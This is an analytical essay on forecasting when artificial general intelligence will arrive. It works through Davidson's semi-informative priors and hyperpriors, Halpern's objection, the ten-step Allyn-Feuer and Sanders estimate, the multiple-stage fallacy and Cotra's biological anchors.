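Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. Their argument is flawed because it applies a result about data in general to human behaviour. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) explains that the proof requires a method that works on any data a fast program could generate, which could include the output of a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse. Human behaviour is far more regular than that; a person's chess moves,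 for example, follow the rules of chess.

If the proof worked, it would also show that no machine can learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, but neural networks have done this since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is feasible, and thinks a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and explain why no learning method happens to suit human data. A proof with this gap should barely change a forecaster's probability of AGI. The proof also concerns a narrower task than AGI, imitating human behaviour, and a system could match people's results without doing that.

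None of these arguments deserves much confidence, but none deserves a probability of 0 either. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to the argument from Gödel, 3% to an extended version of Dreyfus's, 3% to the one about modelling and 2% to a repaired intractability proof. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 9.6%

These numbers are invented. The arguments overlap, which would lower the total, but objections nobody has thought of yet would raise it. Still, the numbers make Davidson's central choice of 10% look sensible.

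### The brain as an existence proof

The main reason to assign a low probability to AGI being impossible is that humans already exist, and Davidson calls a human an existence proof for a generally intelligent system. The brain is a physical object, so no law of nature forbids physical objects from being generally intelligent.

This leaves some possibilities open. Penrose could agree that brains are physical and still deny that a computer can match them. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that brains compute, but think the right program is too hard to find. A machine might also match people only at a far higher price, in which case it wouldn't count as AGI under Davidson's definition.

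Evolution seems to be evidence that AGI is not too difficult to build. If a blind process found a design for human intelligence, engineers with foresight should be able to find one too. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both argued this way. Moravec drew a comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people achieved it.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, identify a problem with the comparison. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone able to ask how hard it was to evolve will find that it evolved on their own planet, because they wouldn't exist otherwise. The observation has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is no evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve. This problem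 doesn't apply to birds, because people would have been around to notice if flight had never evolved.

Whether this reasoning is correct depends on an unsettled question about how to count one's own existence as evidence. The ratio of 1 fits the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all the observers who actually exist. The ratio also requires a universe big enough for intelligence to have evolved somewhere under both hypotheses. The rival Self-Indication Assumption gives extra weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. It would favour easy evolution by something like 10^1000 to 1, which would probably outweigh any prior. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing so strong a conclusion from almost no empirical evidence.

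Those who reject it can look at evidence that doesn't depend on our own existence. Octopuses and ravens evolved intelligence separately from us, and we would exist even if they hadn't, so their intelligence is some evidence that at least part of the route to ours was easy. Ravens are weaker evidence if the extinction of the dinosaurs allowed both clever birds and clever mammals to evolve, because both would then depend on the same lucky event. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence may still be exceedingly hard to evolve, but that the evolutionary record rules out many of the ways it could be hard, which should somewhat raise confidence in human-level AI.

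Even if evolution found intelligence easily, copying the process might be too expensive. They estimate that about 10^25 neurons are alive at once, roughly a tenth of them in insects. A simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, and squeezing a billion years of evolution into one year multiplies the speed by 10^9. The total is

10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second

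and other neuron models give them a range from 10^31 to 10^44. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 managed 10^16. At the rate of improvement they cite, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, a century of progress would only just reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, such as inventing the chemistry of cells, but Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether this would save a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. So the existence of brains is a good reason to give "impossible" a low probability, and a much weaker reason to choose a high first-trial probability.

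### Updating on 64 years without AGI

If AGI is impossible, 64 years of failure were certain. If it is possible, a first-trial probability of 1/N with one virtual success gives those 64 years of failure a probability of (N − 1) / (N + 63), which is 82.4% for N = 300. The failures are therefore 1 / 0.824, or 1.21, times as likely if AGI is impossible. A 10% prior probability of impossibility corresponds to odds of 0.111, and multiplying by 1.21 gives odds of 0.135, or a probability of 12%.

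The chance of AGI by 2036 is then the earlier estimate, made on the assumption that AGI is possible, multiplied by the probability that AGI is possible. For N = 300, that is 4.2% × 0.88, or 3.7%.

| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 failures if AGI is possible | Impossible, as of the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, ignoring impossibility | AGI by 2036, with a 10% prior on impossibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
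| 1/1000 | 94% | 11% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 12% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 15% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 20% | 12% | 9.9% |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1.5% | 88% | 20% | 2.4% |

Allowing that AGI may be impossible moves Laplace's rule from the highest estimate in the table to one of the lowest, because the rule made AGI so likely by 2020 that the failures look like strong evidence of impossibility. Davidson found the same reversal with a 20% prior on impossibility, where raising the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/10 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7.9% to 5.9%. He doesn't think 64 years of failure justify so much confidence that AGI is impossible, and counts this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

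For anyone who uses 1/300, the years since 2020 barely change the probability that AGI is impossible, which will still be 12% if 2026 ends without AGI. The prior on impossibility caps the chance that AGI *ever* arrives at 88% in this model, but it has a modest effect on forecasts for a particular decade. Even a prior of 50% would only lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 1.9%.

### Averaging several priors

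A forecaster may be unsure whether AGI is possible, whether the first-trial probability is 1/100 or 1/1000, and whether to count years or computing power. A hyperprior lets her combine the corresponding priors by giving each one a weight. She has to update the weights as well as the priors, which is easy to overlook.

Davidson explains why with a red button. Someone has tossed a coin. If it landed heads, each press of the button has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if tails, 1%. The chance of a pop on the first press is the average, 40.5%. Suppose the first press is silent. That had a 20% chance under heads and 99% under tails, so the probability of heads falls from 50% to

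0.5 × 0.20 / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 17%

and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to 0.17 × 80% + 0.83 × 1%, or about 14%.

A person who kept the weights at 50% would contradict himself. In Davidson's example, Alex thinks it equally likely that a button pops half the time and that it never pops. He must give three silent presses at least a 50% chance, because a button that never pops would certainly produce them. But if he never changes his weights, he gives each press a 25% chance of a pop, however many silent presses came before. The chance of three silent presses is then 0.75³, or 42%. Someone could make a certain profit by betting with Alex at both probabilities.

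To average several priors for AGI, the forecaster first gives each prior a weight, ignoring the fact that AGI hasn't arrived. She then works out how probable that fact was under each prior, multiplies each weight by that probability, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Finally, she averages the forecasts using the new weights. Here are the steps for three first-trial probabilities that start with equal weights.

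| First-trial probability | Initial weight | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | New weight | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 33.3% | 12% | 7.4% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 33.3% | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 33.3% | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

Updating the weights lowers the average forecast from 9.5% to 5.4%, because the most optimistic prior loses most of its weight. The change is much smaller when the priors assign more similar probabilities to the absence of AGI so far. With equal initial weights on only 1/100 and 1/1000, updating lowers the average from 5.2% to 4.4%. Priors that count failures only from around 2000 also lose little weight, however optimistic they are, because there have been few failures since then.

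### Davidson's final estimates

Davidson reaches his final figures by averaging several priors, and he includes the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. He chose the weights by intuition and gives three sets of inputs.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Start date | 1956 | 85% early, 15% late | 20% early, 80% late |
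| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on impossibility | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly growth in researchers to 2036 | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Most expensive training run by 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
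| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

(His appendix gives 11% instead of 16% for the growth in researchers in the high case.)

The low case starts with weights of 50% on the calendar-year prior, 30% on the researcher-year prior and 20% on AGI being impossible. Davidson puts the chance of no AGI by 2020 at 94% under the calendar-year prior and 90% under the researcher-year prior, and it is 100% if AGI is impossible. These chances are so similar that the weights barely change, to 50%, 29% and 21%. The two priors give AGI about a 1.4% and a 2.1% chance of arriving by 2036, so the average is 0.50 × 1.4% + 0.29 × 2.1%, or 1.3%.

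The central case uses three priors based on computing power. The first sets its first-trial probability by comparing computing power with research. The second uses the amount of computation in a human lifetime of learning. The third uses the far larger amount in all of evolution, and counts failures only from when a training run first used enough computation for researchers to test and debug a brain-sized system. Some entries for the last two priors are reconstructed from Davidson's results for other levels of spending.

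| Prior | Initial weight | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | New weight | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 32.6% | 4.2% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 25.9% | 8.0% |
| Computing power, from research | 5% | 61% | 4.0% | 8.8% |
| Computing power, from a lifetime | 10% | about 50% | 6.6% | about 11.3% |
| Computing power, from evolution | 15% | about 89% | 17.6% | about 16.3% |
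| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13.2% | 0% |

The weighted average is 7.4%, close to the 7.5% that Davidson calculates and rounds to 8%. The prior based on evolution contributes 2.9 of those 7.4 percentage points, although it started with only 15% of the weight. Without it, the estimate would be 5.5%. Assuming that AGI is possible would raise the estimate to 8.5%, so the result depends more on how a forecaster counts trials than on whether she allows for impossibility. Davidson reports that halving the number of virtual successes has an even smaller effect, lowering his result to 6.6%.

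The first-trial probability has a large effect in every case. In the low case, changing it alone from 1/1000 to 1/300 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 1.3% to about 3%. In the high case, the high first-trial probability has more effect because the late start date excludes most of the failures that would have lowered the estimate.

Davidson argues that decades of failure to build AGI can bring the chance of it arriving by 2036 below about 5%, but can't justify a figure near 1%. In his framework, a figure that low requires someone to have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries. The low case gives AGI little chance of arriving by 2100 mainly because it puts about three-quarters of the probability on AGI being possible but arriving later. It gives a 21% chance that AGI is impossible and a 5% chance that it arrives by 2100.

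When Davidson assumes no AGI by the end of 2025, instead of 2020, the central estimate for 2036 falls to 4.6%.

### Halpern's objection

Joe Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed the report for Davidson, thought the central figure was probably as reasonable as any other single estimate, but he objected to the goal of producing one. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both give heads a probability of 1/2, but with very different confidence. A hyperprior initially represents that difference, but averaging the priors into a single probability removes it.

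An averaged probability doesn't show how much the next piece of evidence should change it. Before the first press, the red button has a 40.5% chance of popping, the same as a second button known to pop 40.5% of the time. After one silent press, the red button's chance falls to 14%, while the second button's stays at 40.5%.

Halpern would keep a set of probability distributions, each with a weight that changes with the evidence, much as in a hyperprior. The usual rule for choosing an action is to average the distributions and pick the action with the highest expected payoff. Halpern prefers to minimise regret, which is the difference between an action's payoff and that of the best available action. He finds each action's largest weighted regret under any of the distributions, then picks the action for which this is smallest. The two rules come to agree as the evidence increasingly favours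 one distribution.

Davidson replied with an example in which they disagree. Someone has to decide whether to invest in AI safety research, with these payoffs:

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

She gives five distributions equal weight. AGI is certain to be far away under four of them and certain to be near under the fifth. The expected payoff is 3/5 if she invests and 1 if she doesn't, so by the usual rule she should not invest. Her regret is 1 if she invests and AGI is far away, and 2 if she doesn't invest and AGI is near. By Halpern's rule, she should therefore invest.

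His rule is cautious, and a minority view can determine the result. If 99 distributions put AGI far away and one put it near, all with equal weight, the expected payoff of investing would be only 0.03, but the largest regrets would still be 1 and 2. The weights offer some protection, because in this example investing stops being the better choice once the evidence reduces the weight of the "near" distribution to less than half that of the others. But they don't protect against someone who adds an extreme distribution and gives it full weight.

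Davidson accepted that averaging suits people who maximise expected payoff but may not suit others. He had wanted to start with the simplest analysis. Comparing decision rules would have meant specifying what people could do about AGI and how much each action would be worth, which he thought would be a good project for someone else. He also agreed with Halpern that the report probably missed some considerations that nobody had thought of, and that readers should treat it as one perspective on AGI's arrival.

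### Reporting the range

A forecaster can keep some of the information Halpern wants without adopting his decision rule. In robust Bayesian analysis, statisticians choose a set of priors that a reasonable person might hold, update each on the same evidence, and report the lowest and highest results. The wider the gap between the two, the more the answer depends on the choice of prior and the less the evidence has settled the question.

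Different reasonable priors give widely different probabilities of AGI. One set of priors has first-trial probabilities from 1/3000 to 1/50, the limits of what Davidson thinks anyone could easily justify, with 0.5 to 1 virtual successes and a 0 to 20% prior probability that AGI is impossible. If each calendar year from 1956 counts as a trial, these priors put the probability of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, between 0.4% and 12%. Including Davidson's most aggressive prior for computing power raises the top of the range to 28%.

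A hyperprior averages the priors in it, so its estimate can't fall outside their range. If the forecaster allows every possible set of weights, the estimate for the central case ranges from 0%, with all the weight on impossibility, to about 16%, with all of it on the prior based on evolution. The lower limit would stay at 0% even if AI could do 99% of human jobs, because no evidence can change a prior that is certain AGI is impossible. A useful set of priors therefore has to exclude that certainty.

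Whether a wide range matters depends on the decision. With the payoffs in Davidson's example, and taking "near" to mean by 2036, investing has the higher expected payoff only if the probability of AGI is above 1/3. Investing is therefore the worse choice under every prior in the range from 0.4% to 28%. If the payoff from investing when AGI is near were 20 instead of 3, the threshold would be 5%, and whether to invest would depend on the choice of prior.

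## Multiplying the steps that AGI would need

Davidson's main priors treat AGI as a single achievement. A forecaster can instead list the separate things that have to happen first, give each a probability, and multiply. For three steps, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Each probability after the first is conditional, which means that the forecaster has to assume the earlier steps have already succeeded.

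### Ten steps and 0.4%

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest. It uses the contest's demanding definition of AGI, roughly an AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and sets the cost limit at $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work.

Valuable tasks include physical ones, so this "transformative AGI" is harder to build than AGI in Davidson's sense. A system wouldn't qualify if it outperformed everyone at every desk job but couldn't install a kitchen, or if it could do everything but cost $200 an hour. Sanders, who works at OpenAI, said he would have given a higher probability to AI that was merely as smart as people.

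| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
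| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The last five factors cover events that could delay AGI past 2043. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe depression at about 0.5% a year, or 10% over 20 years. Their factor of 95% leaves a 5% chance that a depression causes a long enough delay. This implies that about half of severe depressions would do so.

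The lowest factor, 16%, is based on an estimate of the human brain's computing needs. They assumed that a computer needs about a million arithmetic operations to match one firing of a synapse, a connection between two neurons. They then assigned probabilities to a wide range of possible computing needs and averaged the chance of meeting the $25 limit across that range. Sanders said that lowering the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to this step, which would raise the final estimate to between 0.65% and 0.9%.

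Their doubts are mostly about the date, since they gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100.

### Small changes to every factor

Ten steps with a 90% probability each give an overall probability of 35%. At 80% each they give 11%, and at 70% each they give 3%. For an overall probability of 10%, the geometric mean of the ten probabilities has to be about 79%, and for 50%, it has to be 93%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that anything above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities for the steps, and that even 3% is unlikely.

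Changing one factor still leaves the estimate low. If the cost step were certain, the total would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%. Someone interested only in cognitive tasks could also drop the robot step, which would raise the total to 4.2%.

Raising all ten factors moderately has a larger effect. Replacing each factor with its square root turns 16% into 40%, 60% into 77% and 90% into 95%, and raises their product to about 6%. Five steps at 58%, the geometric mean of the original ten factors, also give about 6%. So a person who tends to answer "58% or so" to any question about a hard step will get 6% from a list of five steps and 0.4% from a list of ten, even if both lists describe the same path to AGI.

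### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, so his estimate was 0.5⁶, or about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. At Silver's 50% per stage, the chance of passing the other two was 25%, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

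Yudkowsky calls this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people don't update enough when they imagine the earlier stages going well. For example, a Trump who had won the early contests would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind. People also tend to forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome, and they give middling probabilities to every stage. The markets' figure required something like 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident in 2015.

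Trump's win doesn't by itself show that the 2% estimate was wrong. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry on the idea, accepts this and says the more likely error was giving Trump only a 50% chance at each of the last two stages if he had passed the first four.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described a related effect in their support theory (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of descriptions of events, not of the events themselves. Breaking a description into parts brings more possibilities to mind, so the event seems more probable. In one of their experiments, people put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

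In the theory, each hypothesis has some amount of support in a person's mind, and

judged probability of A = support for A / (support for A + support for the alternative)

Suppose a person's support is 20 for "AGI by 2043" and 80 for "no AGI by 2043", so they judge AGI 20% likely. If a list of ten ways to fail raises their support for failure to 180, their judged probability of AGI falls to 10%, although they have learned nothing new. A ten-step list could plausibly have this effect, but the shorter description doesn't necessarily give the better answer, because the person may have overlooked real obstacles before seeing the list.

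The bias can also inflate the estimated probability of AGI. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which someone lists alternative routes to an outcome. Five independent routes with a 20% chance each give a combined probability of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and adding a sixth would raise it further.

### Steps with a common cause

The first five factors multiply to 1.1%, which is a geometric mean of about 40% each. This product understates the chance of all five by an amount that depends on what they have in common. A model with invented numbers can illustrate this.

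Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI greatly speeds up research and engineering. If it does, each of the five technical steps has a 90% chance of success by 2043, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Any one step, considered alone, then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%. Multiplying 41% by itself five times gives 1.2%. But the correct probability of all five is

0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7 × 0.2⁵ = 17.7%

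The conditional probabilities in this model are 41%, 66%, 83%, 88% and 90%. Each success makes it more likely that research has accelerated, so by the last step the forecaster should be nearly as confident as if she knew that research had sped up.

Sanders answered that he and Allyn-Feuer had allowed for this. Their 46% for chips and power assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and he said their unconditional figure would have been far lower. This is a fair reply to the objection that they multiplied unconditional probabilities, but it doesn't show that they raised the later factors enough. A world in which software can do nearly any job, robots are cheap and the combination costs $25 an hour would have very strong reasons to build more chip factories and power plants, so 46% looks low. But Sanders didn't think a forecaster could assume that AGI helps to build the computers needed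 to train the first AGI.

Sanders and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about this common cause, and both accepted that the speed of AI's self-improvement was probably their biggest disagreement. Christiano expects automated research to shorten the wait for AGI radically. Sanders doubts it, because AI companies could already hire many more clever people and don't, which suggests to him that they are limited more by money and computing power.

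### Steps that AGI could do without

Multiplication gives the probability that every listed step happens. That equals the probability of AGI only if AGI needs all of them.

Christiano objected that many of the steps are matters of degree and can compensate for one another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, for example, and a cleverer system can do more with a clumsy robot. He compared the estimate to a calculation about the sum of five independent, normally distributed quantities. The sum has a 50% chance of being above its average, but requiring each quantity to be above its own average gives 1/32, or about 3%. Using conditional probabilities doesn't help, because the sum can be above average when some of the five are below theirs.

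Sanders pointed out that the estimates for costs and chips allow for many possible levels of computing need. This answers part of the objection, but the fixed list of steps still makes little allowance for a breakthrough in one area making up for failure in another.

The five derailments have a similar problem, since the list has separate factors for events that delay AGI and none for events that speed it up. A critic in the online discussion suggested adding three, namely an international race, key breakthroughs from an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of putting the world back on course, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The world is on course without them in about 1% of cases, and then avoids derailment 38% of the time, so the total is

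0.99 × 14.3% + 0.01 × 38% = 14.5%

The 5% figures are generous, because each event would have to supply everything that was missing, from algorithms to power plants. But even probabilities of 1% each would raise the total to 3.3%. Sanders replied that they hadn't given these scenarios explicit probabilities and that doing so was very reasonable.

He also conceded that the 70% for avoiding derailment by war might be too low. Much of the risk came from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If chip production has already grown massively, as the fifth step requires, Taiwan may matter less.

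### The case for multiplying

The multiplication rule is still a theorem, so anyone who accepts all ten conditional probabilities and agrees that every step is necessary has to accept 0.4%. Someone who thinks the probability is higher needs to say which factor is too low or which step is unnecessary.

Sanders rejected the charge of overconfidence. He considered the component forecasts quite uncertain, and said that this uncertainty made their product small. By his argument, someone who thinks AGI by 2043 is likely has to be confident about all ten steps. That is a good answer to people who believe every step is necessary, but a weaker one to Christiano, who could be unsure about most of the steps and still expect AGI to arrive by some combination of them.

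Yudkowsky used Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, as an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) noted that companies routinely estimate sales by multiplying the shares of customers who get through each stage of a purchase, and he wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

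These successes are encouraging, but they come from settings where forecasters can check their estimates. A company can measure how many visitors reach its checkout page, and tournament questions usually resolve within a year or so. Nobody has a track record of forecasting whether human-level robots will be invented, conditional on several other inventions that also don't exist yet.

### Checking three steps against later evidence

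Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the cost step would require software and hardware together to improve by a factor of at least 100,000, or about 1.8 a year over the 20 years from 2023. Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. Even at the slowest rate, a 100,000-fold drop would take a little over five years.

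But those prices are for tasks AI can already do, and the newest systems often use far more computing power on each problem, as GPT-6 Astra did in its costly run on ARC-AGI-3. Even so, a cost factor of 16% looks too low. Raising it to 50% would bring the total to 1.2%.

The evidence on robots is weaker. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid home robot, at $20,000. If it lasted three years and worked 2,000 hours a year, the purchase price would come to $3.33 an hour, well under the $25 limit. Its abilities are the bigger problem. Sanders suggested judging robot bodies by whether companies pay people to operate them remotely, since a human operator supplies all the intelligence. He took the rarity of such jobs in 2023 as a sign that the bodies weren't good enough. These jobs have begun to appear, since 1X planned to have its staff guide Neo through chores it hadn't learned,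 but a first product for early buyers isn't proof that robots can do most physical work. The estimate of 60% by 2043 still seems reasonable.

Self-driving cars are relevant to two of the steps. Sanders cited them in 2023 as an example of slow learning, because they had needed billions of dollars and vast amounts of data to learn what teenagers pick up quickly. By late 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in five American metropolitan areas, about 16 years after Google started the project. That timeline supports his view that learning from the physical world takes time.

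The same taxis are also evidence against the estimate of computing needs. Christiano calculated that the ten-step estimate gave less than a 15% chance that 10¹⁷ operations per second would be enough to match the whole brain by 2043. If driving uses a tenth of the brain, that suggests a car would need about 10¹⁶ operations per second, but he estimated that existing self-driving cars use around 10¹⁴. The tenth is a guess, but it would have to be far too high to explain the discrepancy.

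### Davidson's conjunctive and sequential models

Davidson's models in which AGI depends on achieving several separate goals give a very different result. In the conjunctive version, each goal has its own semi-informative prior, and in the sequential version, researchers have to achieve the goals one after another. Neither changes the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 very much.

The reason is easiest to see in a worked version. Davidson's central choice for calendar years gives AGI a 25% chance in its first century. If AGI needs two independent goals, each must have a 50% chance in that century to keep the same total. With one virtual success, that means a first-trial probability of 1/101 for each goal, and the chance that both are complete within t years is

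(t / (t + 100))²

This gives 15.2% for the 64 years to 2020 and 19.8% for the 80 years to 2036. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2020, its chance of arriving by 2036 is (19.8 − 15.2) / (100 − 15.2), which is 5.3% using the unrounded figures. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Independent goals | First-trial probability of each | AGI in the first 10 years | AGI in the first 100 years | AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020 |
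|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/300 | 3.2% | 25% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 1/101 | 0.8% | 25% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 1/42 | 0.1% | 25% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 1/16 | 0.01% | 25% | 6.6% |

Early success is very unlikely with ten goals, because researchers would have to achieve all ten early. By 2020 they have had 64 years to work on each goal and may have completed many of them. If researchers have to achieve two goals in sequence, and the chance within a century is again 25%, the probability of success is about 0.8% in the first decade and 5.4% by 2036, almost the same as for two goals pursued together.

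In these models, the forecaster knows that AGI doesn't exist but not which goals remain. With two independent goals, the 5.3% estimate is an average over two possibilities. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9% if one goal is complete at the end of 2020 and 0.8% if neither is. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders instead use detailed views about what is still missing.

The models also hold the overall difficulty fixed, so each goal becomes easier as more are added. If each of two goals instead kept the first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 4.2% to 1.4%. A forecaster who adds steps to her list therefore has to decide whether AGI is harder than she thought or whether she has only described in more detail the difficulty she had already counted.

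## Models of AI progress and the priors inside them

Davidson assigns a probability to each trial, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assign one to each step. A forecaster can instead build a model of how AI improves and put priors on its inputs, such as the amount of computing power AGI needs. Each combination of input values produces an arrival date, and the probabilities of the combinations add up to a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the year AGI arrives.

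Such a model can use the evidence about AI progress that Davidson left out, but it still depends on priors because nobody can yet measure some of its inputs.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known early model of this kind. The foundation asked her in 2020 for a report on when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's review of her work. She forecast when a "transformative model" would arrive, meaning a single AI model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

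Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, and then when someone could afford that much. She used the human brain as a guide for the first estimate, but there are several ways to estimate how much computation it took to "train" a brain, and they give very different answers. Epoch AI summarises the ones she used, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | What the training has to match | Median number of operations | Weight |
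|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 65% for all three networks |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, for tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, for tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | |
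| Genome | A network as fast as the brain, with one adjustable number per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | not given | 10% |

Each anchor is a probability distribution around its median, so the table is a hyperprior over the computing power that a transformative model needs. If C is the computing power that someone can afford by a given year, the probability that a transformative model is affordable by then is

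sum over the anchors of: weight × P(requirement is at most C)

C is "effective" computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computers. Cotra assumed that algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. In her model, all three trends eventually level off. The model gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision.

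Failure affects the estimate differently in this model than in Davidson's. A training run that doesn't produce a transformative model is evidence against requirements smaller than that run, but provides little evidence about much larger ones.

### One wrong growth rate

By 2026 a median of 2050 looked late to most forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February of that year, attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She had expected effective computing power to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year in this period, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Better algorithms contributed a factor of 3.0 a year, rather than the 1.3 she had expected. The rest of the gap came from smaller errors, such as leaving out the trend towards longer training runs.

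The effect is easy to reproduce. In 2020, GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train. The median for the medium-horizon network is 3 × 10^34, which is 11.5 factors of ten higher. Growth of 3.6 times a year adds 0.556 factors of ten annually, so the gap takes 11.5 / 0.556 = 21 years to close, which gives 2041. Growth of 10.7 times a year adds 1.03 factors of ten, and the gap closes in 11 years, in 2031. (Cotra's own dates were later than the first of these because she expected growth to slow.)

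Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less. At 3.6 times a year, the median dates for the lifetime and evolution anchors are 2029 and 2052, 23 years apart. At 10.7 times a year, they are 2025 and 2037, less than 13 years apart. Critics had mostly attacked the anchors, and the comparison with evolution does look bizarre, but checking the growth rate could have been more useful, even for someone who distrusted every weight in the table.

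At the faster growth rate, effective computing power reaches about 10^29 operations by the end of 2026, which is above the lifetime anchor's median. If nobody has trained a transformative model by then, that anchor should lose much of its weight. But its weight is only 5%, so dropping it altogether multiplies each of the other weights by just 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05.

Cotra had acknowledged the weak point, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She relied mainly on the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used, which found that the computation needed fell by half every 16 months, or by a factor of 1.7 a year. She lengthened the halving time because image recognition is a narrow problem that many researchers were working on directly, and progress towards a transformative model might be slower. Her reasoning was sensible, but later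 research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found most of the savings, so she should have shortened the halving time instead.

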